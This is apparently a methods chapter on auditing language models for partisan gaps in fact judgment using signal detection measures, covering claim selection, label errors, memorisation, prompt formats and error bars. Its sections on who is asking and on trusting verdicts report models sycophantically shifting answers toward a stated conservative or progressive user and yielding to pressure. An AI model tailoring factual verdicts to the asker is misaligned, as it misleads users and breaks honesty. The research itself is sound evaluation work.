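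The false items leaned more conservative than the true ones, by about half a point on a scale from −2 to 2. When Clemm von Hohenberg drew subsets of his data in which the true and false items were politically balanced, both differences between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear. A researcher who started with a balanced set might have reported that the two groups were alike.

Both answers are right, because they concern different populations of claims. A balanced set shows how people respond when each side has the same number of true claims and the same number of false ones, while a sample of real news shows how well they judge the claims in circulation. This sample only approximates what circulates, though, because it includes 40 items each from the Google News and fact-checked collections, and the Google News collection was more than a thousand times larger.

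A language model's sensitivity gap or threshold gap also depends on the population of claims used to measure it. "This model has a threshold gap of 0.4" is incomplete without a phrase such as "on statements by members of Congress that PolitiFact checked between 2020 and 2024". A tester can define such a population, sort it into the four cells and draw the same number of claims at random from each. Drawing extra claims at random from a cell with few claims makes the estimate of its rate more precise without biasing it, but picking the clearest or most interesting claims does bias it.

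How raters assign claims to a side also affects the population of claims. Clemm von Hohenberg asked 385 raters to assume the items were accurate and to say whether each was more favourable to liberals or conservatives, and whether it was more consistent with the beliefs of one group or the other. The average answers to the two questions agreed closely. Without the instruction to assume accuracy, a rater who thinks a claim is an obvious lie may decide that it embarrasses the side it was meant to help. Discarding claims that favour neither side would remove 67 of the 240 in Garrett and Bond's set.

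### Difficult claims and poorly informed models

The main alternative explanation for a sensitivity gap is that one side's claims are harder to judge. Suppose a model places claims on a scale from "looks false" to "looks true" and calls a claim true if it falls above 1, whichever side the claim favours. True claims average 2 for both sides. False left-favourable claims are crude and average 0, while false right-favourable claims average 0.5 because they are subtler, slightly misusing a real statistic.

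| Claims | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-favourable | .84 | .16 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Right-favourable | .84 | .31 | 1.50 | −0.25 |

The tester would report a sensitivity gap of 0.50 and a threshold gap of 0.25, even though the model treats the two sides alike. Random sampling does not solve this problem, because if subtle falsehoods are more common on the right in the chosen population, a random sample will reproduce that difference. The result would correctly describe the model's performance on those claims but would be a poor guide to how it treats the two sides.

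One remedy is to match true and false claims in pairs. Rothermel and colleagues balanced their benchmark by having language models write corrected versions of about 32,000 faulty claims. They then used models to screen out the 23% of corrections that nobody would plausibly share, such as overly specific ones. Pairing each faulty claim with its correction keeps the subject the same and reduces the differences in style between true and false claims.

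Correcting a false political claim often reverses the side it favours. If the right-favourable claim "Violent crime rose after the city cut its police budget" is false, the correction may be "Violent crime fell after the city cut its police budget", which favours the left. A test made only of such pairs cannot detect a sensitivity gap in a model that always accepts one claim of each pair and rejects the other. Suppose the model is right about 90% of the facts that help the left and 70% of those that help the right. Its hit rate is .90 for left-favourable claims and .70 for right-favourable ones. Its false-alarm rates are .30 and .10 respectively, because whenever it rejects a fact that helps one side, it accepts a falsehood that helps the other. Then d' is 1.81 on both sides, while c is −0.38 for left-favourable claims and 0.38 for right-favourable ones, so the model's weaker knowledge of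 facts that help the right would look like pure response bias.

A tester can choose claims in parallel pairs, with the same kind of claim about each party and both claims true or both false. For example, one claim might say that a Democratic governor raised a tax after promising not to, and the other that a Republican governor did the same. The two claims can share their wording, date and type of source. However, many political subjects have no counterpart on the other side, so a set of parallel claims covers a narrower range of political claims than the news does.

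Pretesting claims with people is another remedy. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) recommend it for studies of people in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, and published a pretest of political and COVID-19 headlines as an example. For a test of models, equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could rate how plausible and familiar each claim seems. The tester would then choose claims so that the ratings are similar on the two sides, separately for true claims and false claims. Matching the ratings would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a claim that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

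If two models judge the same claims and one has a sensitivity gap of 0.6 while the other has a gap of 0.1, the claims alone cannot explain the difference. This comparison is less informative if one model gets nearly everything right, because hard claims can no longer lower its score much. A gap that every model shares could arise because the claims are harder on one side, or because the models learned from similar text with the same omissions.

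### Errors in the truth labels

H and FA are only as reliable as the fact-checkers' verdicts used to calculate them. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, and Clemm von Hohenberg describes their selection as "somewhat of a black box". He excluded organisations that publish only "false" verdicts and those that mainly check politicians' speeches. The three that remained all stress that they are bipartisan, but he thought some bias in choosing what to check was probably unavoidable. Such a bias can make the selected claims from one side harder to judge or cruder than those from the other, even if every verdict is correct.

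Many verdicts are also graded, so the tester has to divide the grades into true and false. Fontana and colleagues counted "mostly true" as true, and mixed verdicts, "unproven" and "legend" as false. On PolitiFact's six-grade scale, the choice of whether to count "Half true" as true or false could change a gap if that verdict is more common on one side. Clemm von Hohenberg kept only items that the fact-checkers had labelled completely true or completely false. This gives clearer labels but leaves out the disputed claims on which a model's threshold may matter most.

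Some claims are accurate as worded but mislead by omission, so Rothermel and colleagues score missing context separately from accuracy. If a fact-checker marks such a claim false and the model accepts it as literally true, the tester records a false alarm. If one side's claims mislead this way more often, the model will seem too ready to believe that side.

An example shows the effect of skewed labels. A model judges 100 true and 100 false claims from each side, with the same hit rate (H) of .84 and false-alarm rate (FA) of .16 for both sides. The left-favourable labels are all correct, but the fact-checker has wrongly marked 10 of the 100 true right-favourable claims as false. If those ten are typical, the model accepts 8.4 of them on average. It therefore seems to accept 24.4 of the 110 right-favourable claims labelled false, which gives an FA of .22 instead of .16. H stays at .84 for the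 90 claims still labelled true.

| Right-favourable claims | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, typical model | .84 | .16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 10% of truths mislabelled, typical model | .84 | .22 | 1.76 | −0.11 |
| Correct labels, excellent model | .98 | .02 | 4.11 | 0 |
| 10% of truths mislabelled, excellent model | .98 | .11 | 3.29 | −0.41 |

The ten labels give the typical model a false sensitivity gap of 0.23 and make it appear slightly credulous about right-favourable claims. They give the excellent model a sensitivity gap of 0.81 and a threshold gap of 0.41. As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent errors, so labels that were adequate for an older model may be too poor for a newer one.

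Testers can have two people with different politics check each label against the original evidence, without seeing the model's answer. Checking only the claims on which the model and the label disagree would take less work, but it would correct the wrong labels that lower the model's score and miss those that raise it because the model made the same mistake. A random sample of the claims on which they agree needs checking too.

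A claim's label can also become outdated. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, recall that Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021 as the hypothesis gained serious attention. Testers should record the date of each verdict and drop claims whose status has since changed.

### Memorised fact-checks and recent claims

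A model's training data may include the fact-check itself. The model could then repeat the verdict without being able to judge similar claims. If fact-checkers wrote more about one side, or other websites copied the fact-checks about that side more widely, the model could show a sensitivity gap that reflects the reach of the fact-checks.

Lu and Setiawan looked for signs of memory in Qwen3-14B's judgments of 2,554 claims, mostly from 2020. They asked the model whether each claim was true, then asked again with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. Accuracy fell only slightly, from .710 to .678, but the share of true claims the model accepted fell from .42 to .13. Signal detection measures calculated from their rates show a larger change than the accuracy figures suggest.

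| Version of the claims | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .421 | .154 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Names and dates masked | .131 | .063 | 0.41 | 1.33 |

Masking also removes information that anyone would need to judge the claim, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL as a control. Its training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the events. GPT-2-XL accepted more true claims after masking, and its confidence shifted by about the same amount on true and false claims. Qwen's confidence fell about three times as much on true claims as on false ones. The difference supports the idea that Qwen was recalling outcomes, although GPT-2-XL is a weak comparison because it was right less often than a model that always answered "false" would have been.

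A test of d' is meant to measure knowledge such as who won an election, not recall of a fact-checker's verdict. The masking experiment cannot separate the two. Web search creates a more obvious shortcut. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, search-enabled GPT models linked to the PolitiFact article under test in 44% to 59% of their answers.

Using claims that arose after training rules out most memorised verdicts, but some of these claims can still be settled from older information. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims from fact-checks published in the last quarter of 2025 and asked six models to write fact-checks from memory. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims could probably be settled from information in its training data. One of these was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028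 Senate run, which a model can reject by combining his birth year with the minimum age for senators.

He and colleagues call such claims contaminated because they want to test how well systems find new evidence. These claims are less of a problem for a test of judgment, since working out an answer from known facts is part of telling true from false, but they still need to be equally common on both sides. With web search, all six models scored higher on the contaminated claims, by up to 11 points on a measure that averages performance across verdicts.

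A model's training cutoff is uncertain. *LLMLagBench (2025)*, a benchmark of dated events, found that the cutoffs developers declare can be wrong by months or years, and that one model can have several partial cutoffs. A tester should therefore leave a wide margin around the declared date. A tester comparing models can also keep only claims that are new to all of them, as *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking (2026)* does.

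A claim's date can also affect how well a model judges it. In *RealFactBench (2025)*, GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 and 49% on a later set. The evidence for such a decline is mixed, and He and colleagues note that Fontana and colleagues found one only for true claims. With that pattern, if H fell from .84 to .69 while FA stayed at .16, d' would fall from 1.99 to 1.49 and c would rise from 0 to 0.25. The model would look less informed and more sceptical about whichever side had the newer claims, so the dates should match across the four cells.

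Recent true claims are especially scarce. After He and colleagues removed every claim that any of their models might have judged from memory, 154 remained. Only 19 of those were true, an average of fewer than ten per side. A tester who wants recent claims will have to take most of the true ones from sources other than fact-checkers, such as official statistics and voting records, and then rewrite all the claims in one style so that the wording does not reveal which came from a fact-checker.

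## Asking the model for a verdict

After choosing the claims, a tester has to decide whether to ask the model for a verdict, a rating, a probability or a choice between two claims. These answers carry different information. Wording matters too, and even the order of the answer options can move a model's threshold about as far as party loyalty moves people's.

### Five response formats

| Format | Answer | What it can identify |
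|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "True" or "false" | d' and c, assuming normal curves with equal standard deviations |
| Rating | A step on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true" | d', several thresholds, and whether the standard deviations are equal |
| Token probability | None needed; the tester reads how likely the model is to write "true" | How well the model ranks claims, even if its verdicts are all the same, and c |
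| Stated probability | A number, such as "70%" | The same as a rating, plus calibration |
| Forced choice | Which of two claims is true | d', but not c |

Verdicts give one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for each side. With a rating scale, the tester can count only "definitely true" as acceptance, then add "probably true", and so on. Each cutoff gives another pair of rates, and the pairs trace an ROC curve. Asking for a rating can change a model's later behaviour, so each claim needs a new conversation.

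A stated probability works like a finer rating scale and requires no special access to the model. But the model generates this number as text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities.

Those internal probabilities are available for many models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Laubrock scored each text by the log probability of one answer word minus that of the other, adding up alternative spellings and averaging over both orders of the answer options. He left a condition out of his statistical comparisons if the model gave the two words together less than 30% of its probability. The score involves no random sampling, so it does not vary between runs, as written answers can when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is high.

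The score is most useful when verdicts hardly vary. In one of Laubrock's tasks, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Those verdicts reveal almost nothing about discrimination, but the scores still ranked the texts, sometimes in the wrong order. Laubrock made reasoning models skip their reasoning, so their scores describe an immediate answer, which might differ from the verdict they would reach after reasoning.

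### Why forced choice removes the threshold

In a forced choice, the tester shows the model a true claim and a false claim and asks which is true. According to signal detection theory, the model picks the one that looks truer, so it is right whenever the true claim lies farther along the line from "looks false" to "looks true". If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two positions has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. If PC is the proportion of correct choices, then z(PC) = d'/√2, which gives:

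d' = √2 · z(PC)

The threshold does not appear in the formula. If a model has a higher threshold for right-favourable claims, that threshold applies to both claims in the pair, so the model's choice stays the same. The table gives the formula's results for the imaginary models from the first section.

| Claims and model | d' | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-favourable, both models | 1.99 | .84 | .92 |
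| Right-favourable, ill-informed model | 0.99 | .69 | .76 |
| Right-favourable, sceptical model | 2.05 | .69 | .93 |

The two models' verdicts on right-favourable claims were equally accurate, but forced choice clearly distinguishes the models. Forced choice cannot show that the second model is sceptical, so a tester who wants to measure the threshold gap also needs verdicts or scores.

Laubrock used the same formula with the AUC in place of PC. The AUC is the proportion of all true–false pairs in which the true claim has the higher score, so token probabilities can replace a forced choice between the claims in every pair. Tests with more than two options need a different formula to convert scores to d'. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), for example, describes a test with four possible answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions.

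Forced choice introduces a bias of its own, because a model may favour whichever claim comes first. Suppose it is right 98% of the time when the true claim comes first and 76% of the time when it comes second. Putting the average of 87% into the formula gives a d' of 1.59. The correct calculation compares how often the model picks the first claim when that claim is true (98%) and when it is false (24%). The difference between the z-scores of these two rates, divided by √2, gives a d' of 1.95. The tester therefore needs to show every pair in both orders and record the results for each order separately.

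Both claims in a pair also have to favour the same side. A false claim and its correction often favour opposite sides, so they make a poor pair. A better pair might be "violent crime rose by 8%" and "violent crime rose by 40%", if one of the figures is right.

Mixed pairs could, however, help show whether a model has a higher threshold for right-favourable claims or sees them all as less likely to be true, which verdicts leave open. Suppose a model has a d' of 2 on each side and a threshold gap of 1. If only the threshold differs, the model should choose correctly in 92% of mixed pairs, whichever side the true claim favours. If right-favourable claims instead look less true to the model by 1, the model should be right 98% of the time when the true claim favours the left and 76% when it favours the right. This test assumes that the model compares the two claims directly. If it judges each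 against its own threshold first, both explanations predict the same result.

### Wording and answer order

Laubrock also measured how far a prompt can move the criterion in the authorship task. Reversing the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16. One base model labeled 89% of short chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other. For comparison, the difference in c between congenial and uncongenial headlines was 0.80 in Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment.

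Telling the models what share of the texts came from AI had an even larger effect. When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, c moved by 1.19 on average and d' by 0.14. Models use such information unevenly. Base models moved 6% to 51% as far as an ideal reasoner would have, while five of the six post-trained models moved 1.3 to 3.9 times as far. Telling a model that half the claims are true may therefore not put its threshold in the middle.

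A model's verdict can also depend on whether the question asks if a claim is true or if it is false. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this habit with questions about legal texts in three languages. Some versions of a question offered two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". Others asked for a "yes" or "no" answer to whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. In English, the models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent label, such as "Void". Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

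His counts also support a different reading, that most of the models leaned towards "yes". A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?" for each of the 3,394 English items, so half of its answers to these two questions would be "yes". Four of the five models said "yes" 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. The two-label question may be a poor baseline because the label corresponding to "yes" usually came first in it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports that some models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

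A tester can ask both "Is this true?" and "Is this false?" about a political claim, and count "no" to the second question as accepting the claim. The hypothetical model below has a d' of 2 and a bias towards answering "yes".

| Question | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this true?" | .88 | .21 | −0.20 |
| "Is this false?" | .66 | .05 | 0.60 |

The average of the two criteria, 0.20, measures the model's scepticism about the claims. Half the difference, 0.40, measures its lean towards "yes". A tester who asked only the first question would have wrongly concluded that the model was credulous.

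A lean toward one answer that is equally strong for both sides cancels out of the threshold gap, unless it is so strong that the verdicts stop varying. When Laubrock asked about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", two base models answered "False" almost every time, with c at 2.6 and 3.0. With thresholds that extreme, a gap between the sides would barely show in the verdicts.

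### A general tendency to say "true"

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, measured how often eight models judged hotel reviews to be truthful. They used 200 reviews, half from real guests and half from people who had invented their stay. Each model judged every review with three prompts, making 4,800 judgments in total. The study reports each model's truth-bias (the share of reviews it called truthful) and its accuracy on each kind of review. The first prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, and for this prompt H and FA, and then d' and c, can be calculated from the reported accuracies.

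| Judge | Type | Called truthful | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 57.5% | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | Non-reasoning | 94.5% | 1.04 | −1.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 66.5% | 1.16 | −0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Non-reasoning | 79.5% | 0.97 | −0.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 92.5% | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Non-reasoning | 60.0% | 0.21 | −0.25 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 94.0% | 0.27 | −1.61 |
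| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Non-reasoning | 53.0% | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| People (earlier research) | | 63.9% | 0.14 | −0.36 |

GPT-4.1 classified 54.5% of the reviews correctly and o3 classified 67%, but their similar d' values suggest that they differ little in ability. GPT-4.1's accuracy was lower mostly because it labeled nearly every review genuine. Its d' is imprecise, though, because it labeled only one of the 100 genuine reviews a lie. If it had labeled three of them lies, its d' would have been 0.60.

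Barkett and colleagues paired reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same company. Over all three prompts, the reasoning models called 59% of the reviews truthful on average and the others 71%. The result depends on which models are compared. In the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model called more reviews truthful than the non-reasoning one. The averages also leave out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were not in any pair. Including them reverses the order, with 67% for reasoning models and 64% for the others.

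The comparison with people also depends on the prompt. With the first prompt, both groups of paired models were more trusting on average than people, although o3, V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were less trusting. With the prompt that gave the true share of invented reviews, the paired reasoning models called 57% of reviews truthful, compared with 59% for people. The human figures come from earlier work, so the people and the models may not have judged the same texts.

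The wording of the prompt can matter a lot. When it warned Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the text might be deceptive, the share of reviews the model called truthful fell from 66.5% to 29%. Its c rose from −0.50 to 0.56, and its d' fell from 1.16 to 0.56. Barkett and colleagues interpret very trusting answers as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user. But these prompts included no user opinion to agree with, so the data show a low threshold for answering "truthful" but not its cause. Judging whether a stranger stayed at a hotel is also a different skill from judging a political fact, so these c values don't indicate how the same models would treat political claims.

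### Who is speaking

A party's name can change how a model labels a political statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. They gave four older models from OpenAI and Meta each statement without a party name and with each of four party names. For example, a statement could begin "We Greens stand for..." even if another party had written it. The models labelled each statement's stance on immigration as positive, neutral or negative.

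The Green label raised the probability that the models answered "positive" by 13.9 percentage points, and the centre-left Social Democrats' label raised it by 6.7. The far-right Freedom Party's label lowered it by 15.9 points. In the original experiment with ten human coders, only the Green and Freedom Party labels had a clear effect. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affected the models more than the people. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method. With the method that best matches the human study, the Green label's effect was 45.6 points for models and 22 for people.

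This experiment measured how models interpret a statement, not whether they believe it, and a party's name is reasonable evidence of what a vague statement means. The speaker's identity can also be evidence of whether a claim is true, since some politicians are more reliable than others. An audit of claims should still omit names where possible, so that it does not measure trust in the speakers. To measure the speaker's effect, the tester can attribute the same claims to a Democrat, to a Republican and to no one. Any differences in c then cannot be due to one side's claims being harder to judge.

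### Who is asking

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026) varied who was asking, instead of who the speaker was, and collected 30,990 responses from six models. The main comparison used the 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", others introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat, and others had no introduction.

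| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70% to 77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The study measured the distance between each model's answers and those of each party's supporters. The average shift was 0.081 towards a conservative asker and 0.010 towards a progressive one, a ratio of about eight. The shift towards progressive askers was smaller partly because the models already leaned left and had less room to move that way. The ratio also depends on the measure and is clearly smaller in the percentages above.

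The researchers suggest that a prompt with no stated asker still implies one. They asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, using the 30 most partisan questions. With no introduction, the models named the option Democrats prefer 75% of the time, closer to the 87% for a progressive asker than to the 19% for a conservative one. When asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. Models' accounts of their own behaviour may be wrong, but these fit the other results. The researchers accept that the introduction probably also worked to some extent as an instruction to answer like a Republican.

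All of these questions concerned opinions, so applying the result to factual verdicts is an inference. The effect may be smaller there, because *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models are more sycophantic on subjective tasks than on objective ones. But models also give in to pressure on questions with right answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), this lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and reasoning models drifted as much as the others.

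If a conservative asker makes a model more likely to accept right-favourable claims, both true and false, c for those claims will fall. The threshold gap would then depend on the asker, and an audit with a single prompt would report the gap for one asker as if it were a fixed property of the model. It may be impossible to remove every cue about the asker, since even a bare test question could suggest a researcher. An audit should therefore repeat the test with no stated asker, a conservative asker and a progressive asker, and report the gap for each.

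*AssertBench* (2025) tests this with facts. A user presents a true statement and says that it is correct, that it is incorrect, or that they don't know. The benchmark measures how often the model's verdict stays the same when the user's opinion changes. Adding false statements would make it possible to measure the false-alarm rate and so calculate d' and c for each kind of user.

### Undecided answers and refusals

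Models don't always give a verdict. Suppose a model judges 200 true right-favourable claims, accepts 120, rejects 40 and leaves 40 undecided. If the tester counts undecided answers as failures to accept, H is 120/200, or .60. If the tester leaves them out, H is 120/160, or .75.

The choice of rule can create or remove a gap. Suppose the model also accepts 20 of 200 false right-favourable claims and leaves 40 undecided. It decides every left-favourable claim, accepting 150 of 200 true ones and 25 of 200 false ones.

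| Claims | Undecided answers | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-favourable | None | .75 | .125 | 1.82 | 0.24 |
| Right-favourable | Count as not accepted | .60 | .10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Right-favourable | Left out | .75 | .125 | 1.82 | 0.24 |

The model has a sensitivity gap and a threshold gap of almost 0.3 each under the first rule, but neither under the second. The first rule shows how often a user with a true claim is told that it is true. The second describes only the verdicts the model gives, so it can make a model look better than it is if the model avoids the hard claims on one side. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study in which people guessed whether their teammates were human or AI, followed the second rule, leaving "not sure" answers out of d' and reporting them separately.

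Undecided answers can be common. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to check 500 claims from memory. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 235, or 47%. When the same model worked within a system that retrieved evidence, the figure was 2.4%. Bakke and Heggelund contrast the 47% with an earlier study in which ChatGPT 3.5, also working from memory, left only 1% to 8% of claims undecided.

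Bakke and Heggelund also had the model write short fact-checking passages that supported or refuted each claim. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims (18.8%) when asked for support, but for only two (0.4%) when asked for a refutation. One refusal concerned the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. The final verdicts changed little. The share of "Supported" verdicts rose by four percentage points when the system began from supportive passages. The researchers did not sort the claims by party, so their results do not show whether refusals affect one side more. If refusals did, and the same caution carried over to verdicts, the model would accept fewer of that side's claims without calling them false.

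A tester could forbid undecided answers, but the forced guesses may have their own bias, and ordinary users do not forbid such answers. It is better to allow undecided answers and report d' and c under both rules, with the number of undecided answers and refusals for true and false claims on each side. If a gap appears under only one rule, these counts will show how much of it comes from claims the model declined to judge.

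## Computing the two gaps

Suppose a tester gives a model 800 political claims, with 200 true and 200 false ones favouring each side, and the model answers "true" or "false" to each. The following counts are invented.

| Claims | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | H | FA | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-favourable | 180 of 200 | 40 of 200 | .90 | .20 | .850 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
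| Right-favourable | 150 of 200 | 16 of 200 | .75 | .08 | .835 | 2.08 | 0.37 |

For the left-favourable claims, z(.90) is 1.28 and z(.20) is −0.84, so d' is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c is −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. For the right-favourable claims, z(.75) is 0.67 and z(.08) is −1.41, so d' is 2.08 and c is 0.37. The sensitivity gap is 0.04, and discrimination is slightly better among left-favourable claims. The threshold gap is 0.59, and the threshold is higher for right-favourable claims.

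Accuracy barely differs between the sides. The model rejected 30 more true claims on the right than on the left, but it also rejected 24 more false ones, so it made six more errors on the right, out of 400 judgments on each side. Users would notice a bigger difference in how often the model rejects true claims and accepts false ones. It rejects 25% of true claims that favour the right and 10% of those that favour the left. It accepts 8% of false claims that favour the right and 20% of those that favour the left.

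### Standard errors

Another 800 claims from the same population would have given somewhat different counts. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) recommends treating a test's questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. The standard error then describes how much a result would vary between such samples.

The calculation starts with a single rate. If the model would accept a proportion p of all the claims in a cell's population, the observed rate in a random sample of n claims has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The z-transform stretches this variation. Near a given p, a small change in the rate changes z by 1/φ(z) times as much, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Variances grow with the square of the stretch, so:

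var(z) ≈ p(1 − p) / (n · φ(z)²)

H and FA come from different claims, so their errors are independent and the variances add, even though d' subtracts one z-score from the other:

var(d') = var(z(H)) + var(z(FA))

The criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-scores. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so var(c) is a quarter of var(d'). The table applies the formula to the audit.

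| Rate | z | φ(z) | Variance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-favourable, H = .90 | 1.28 | .175 | .0146 |
| Left-favourable, FA = .20 | −0.84 | .280 | .0102 |
| Right-favourable, H = .75 | 0.67 | .318 | .0093 |
| Right-favourable, FA = .08 | −1.41 | .149 | .0167 |

The sensitivity gap combines all four rates, so its variance is the sum of the last column, .0508. Its standard error is the square root of this sum, 0.225, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 0.44. The threshold gap has half the standard error, 0.113, and an interval of ±0.22. The sensitivity gap could plausibly lie from −0.40 to 0.49, and the threshold gap from 0.36 to 0.81.

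Data from people also show that d' is harder to measure than c. In Hubeny and colleagues' study of political headlines, participants varied about equally on the two measures, with standard deviations of 0.49 for d' and 0.50 for c. The reliability (the share of variation that is not measurement error) was .68 for d' and .91 for c. These figures imply about 3.4 times as much error variance in d' as in c, close to the factor of four in the formula.

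The formula for var(z) is an approximation, which Jeff Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, compared with exact calculations that add up the probabilities of every possible count. He found it quite accurate for confidence intervals when d' is at most 2.5 and each cell has more than 50 to 100 trials. The invented audit is well within this range. For an observed d' of 2 and 256 trials per cell, for example, the exact upper limit is 2.256 and the approximate one is 2.262.

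The approximation does worse for very accurate judges. When the true d' is 4, its variance is about 50% too large with 64 trials per cell, but about 15% too small with 128. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, tested it in simulations with 20 to 80 trials per cell, using observed rates because a tester doesn't know the true ones. It sometimes severely overestimated the variance, and they recommend the exact method instead. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper on language-model tests in general, argues that intervals based on the central limit theorem, the usual justification for the normal approximation, tend instead to understate uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. For small cells or extreme rates, a tester should use the exact method.

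### A small gap with a wide interval

The audit's estimate of the sensitivity gap is close to zero, but the interval includes both a d' 0.40 higher for right-favourable claims and one 0.49 higher for left-favourable claims, so the audit does not show that the model discriminates equally well on both sides. With a neutral threshold, a d' of 2.1 gives 85% accuracy and a d' of 1.7 gives 80%. Poorer discrimination could therefore make the model five percentage points less accurate on one side, and this audit could easily fail to detect it.

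The intervals narrow slowly, because halving their width takes four times as many claims. If the rates stayed the same, they would be:

| Claims per cell | Claims in total | Interval for sensitivity gap | Interval for threshold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | ±0.88 | ±0.44 |
| 200 | 800 | ±0.44 | ±0.22 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | ±0.20 | ±0.10 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | ±0.10 | ±0.05 |

With 200 claims per cell, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a sensitivity gap of 0.63 or a threshold gap of 0.32. A set of claims large enough to detect a threshold gap can therefore be far too small to detect a sensitivity gap of the same size. If many such audits reported threshold gaps and few reported sensitivity gaps, part of the reason could be that threshold gaps are estimated more precisely.

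To argue that discrimination is practically equal, the tester first has to decide how large a gap would matter. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, describe a "region of practical equivalence", a range of values around zero too small to matter. One rule is to call an effect negligible only if its whole 95% interval falls inside that range. If the tester chose a range of ±0.2 and the estimate stayed at 0.04, the audit would need about 1,600 claims per cell. A range of ±0.1, which Zloteanu and Vuorre use as an example but admit is arbitrary, would require more than 12,000.

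The scarcest kind of claim limits the audit's precision. Garrett and Bond's set of viral news had only 12 true right-favourable statements. If the invented audit had 12 claims of that kind and 200 of each of the other three, the interval for the sensitivity gap would be ±0.87. Even unlimited claims of the other three kinds would narrow it only to ±0.77.

The tester could report the result like this: "In this set, the model's threshold for accepting a claim was 0.59 higher for right-favourable claims (95% interval 0.36 to 0.81). We found no clear difference in discrimination, but cannot rule out a difference in d' of nearly half a standard deviation." As with any criterion estimated from true-or-false answers, the higher threshold could also mean that the model finds all right-favourable claims somewhat less plausible.

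Testers who compare several models, prompts and askers also need to allow for chance findings. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with .05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with .05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The threshold gap in the invented audit is more than five standard errors from zero, so it would easily remain significant after this correction with 20 tests.

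### Rates of 0 and 1

If the model accepts every true claim in a cell, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so d' has no usable value. This is likely for strong models in small tests. A model that accepts 98% of true claims in the long run has a 67% chance of accepting all 20 in a cell of 20 true claims, but only a 2% chance of accepting all 200 in a cell of 200. Weak models can also reach extreme rates by giving the same answer to every claim.

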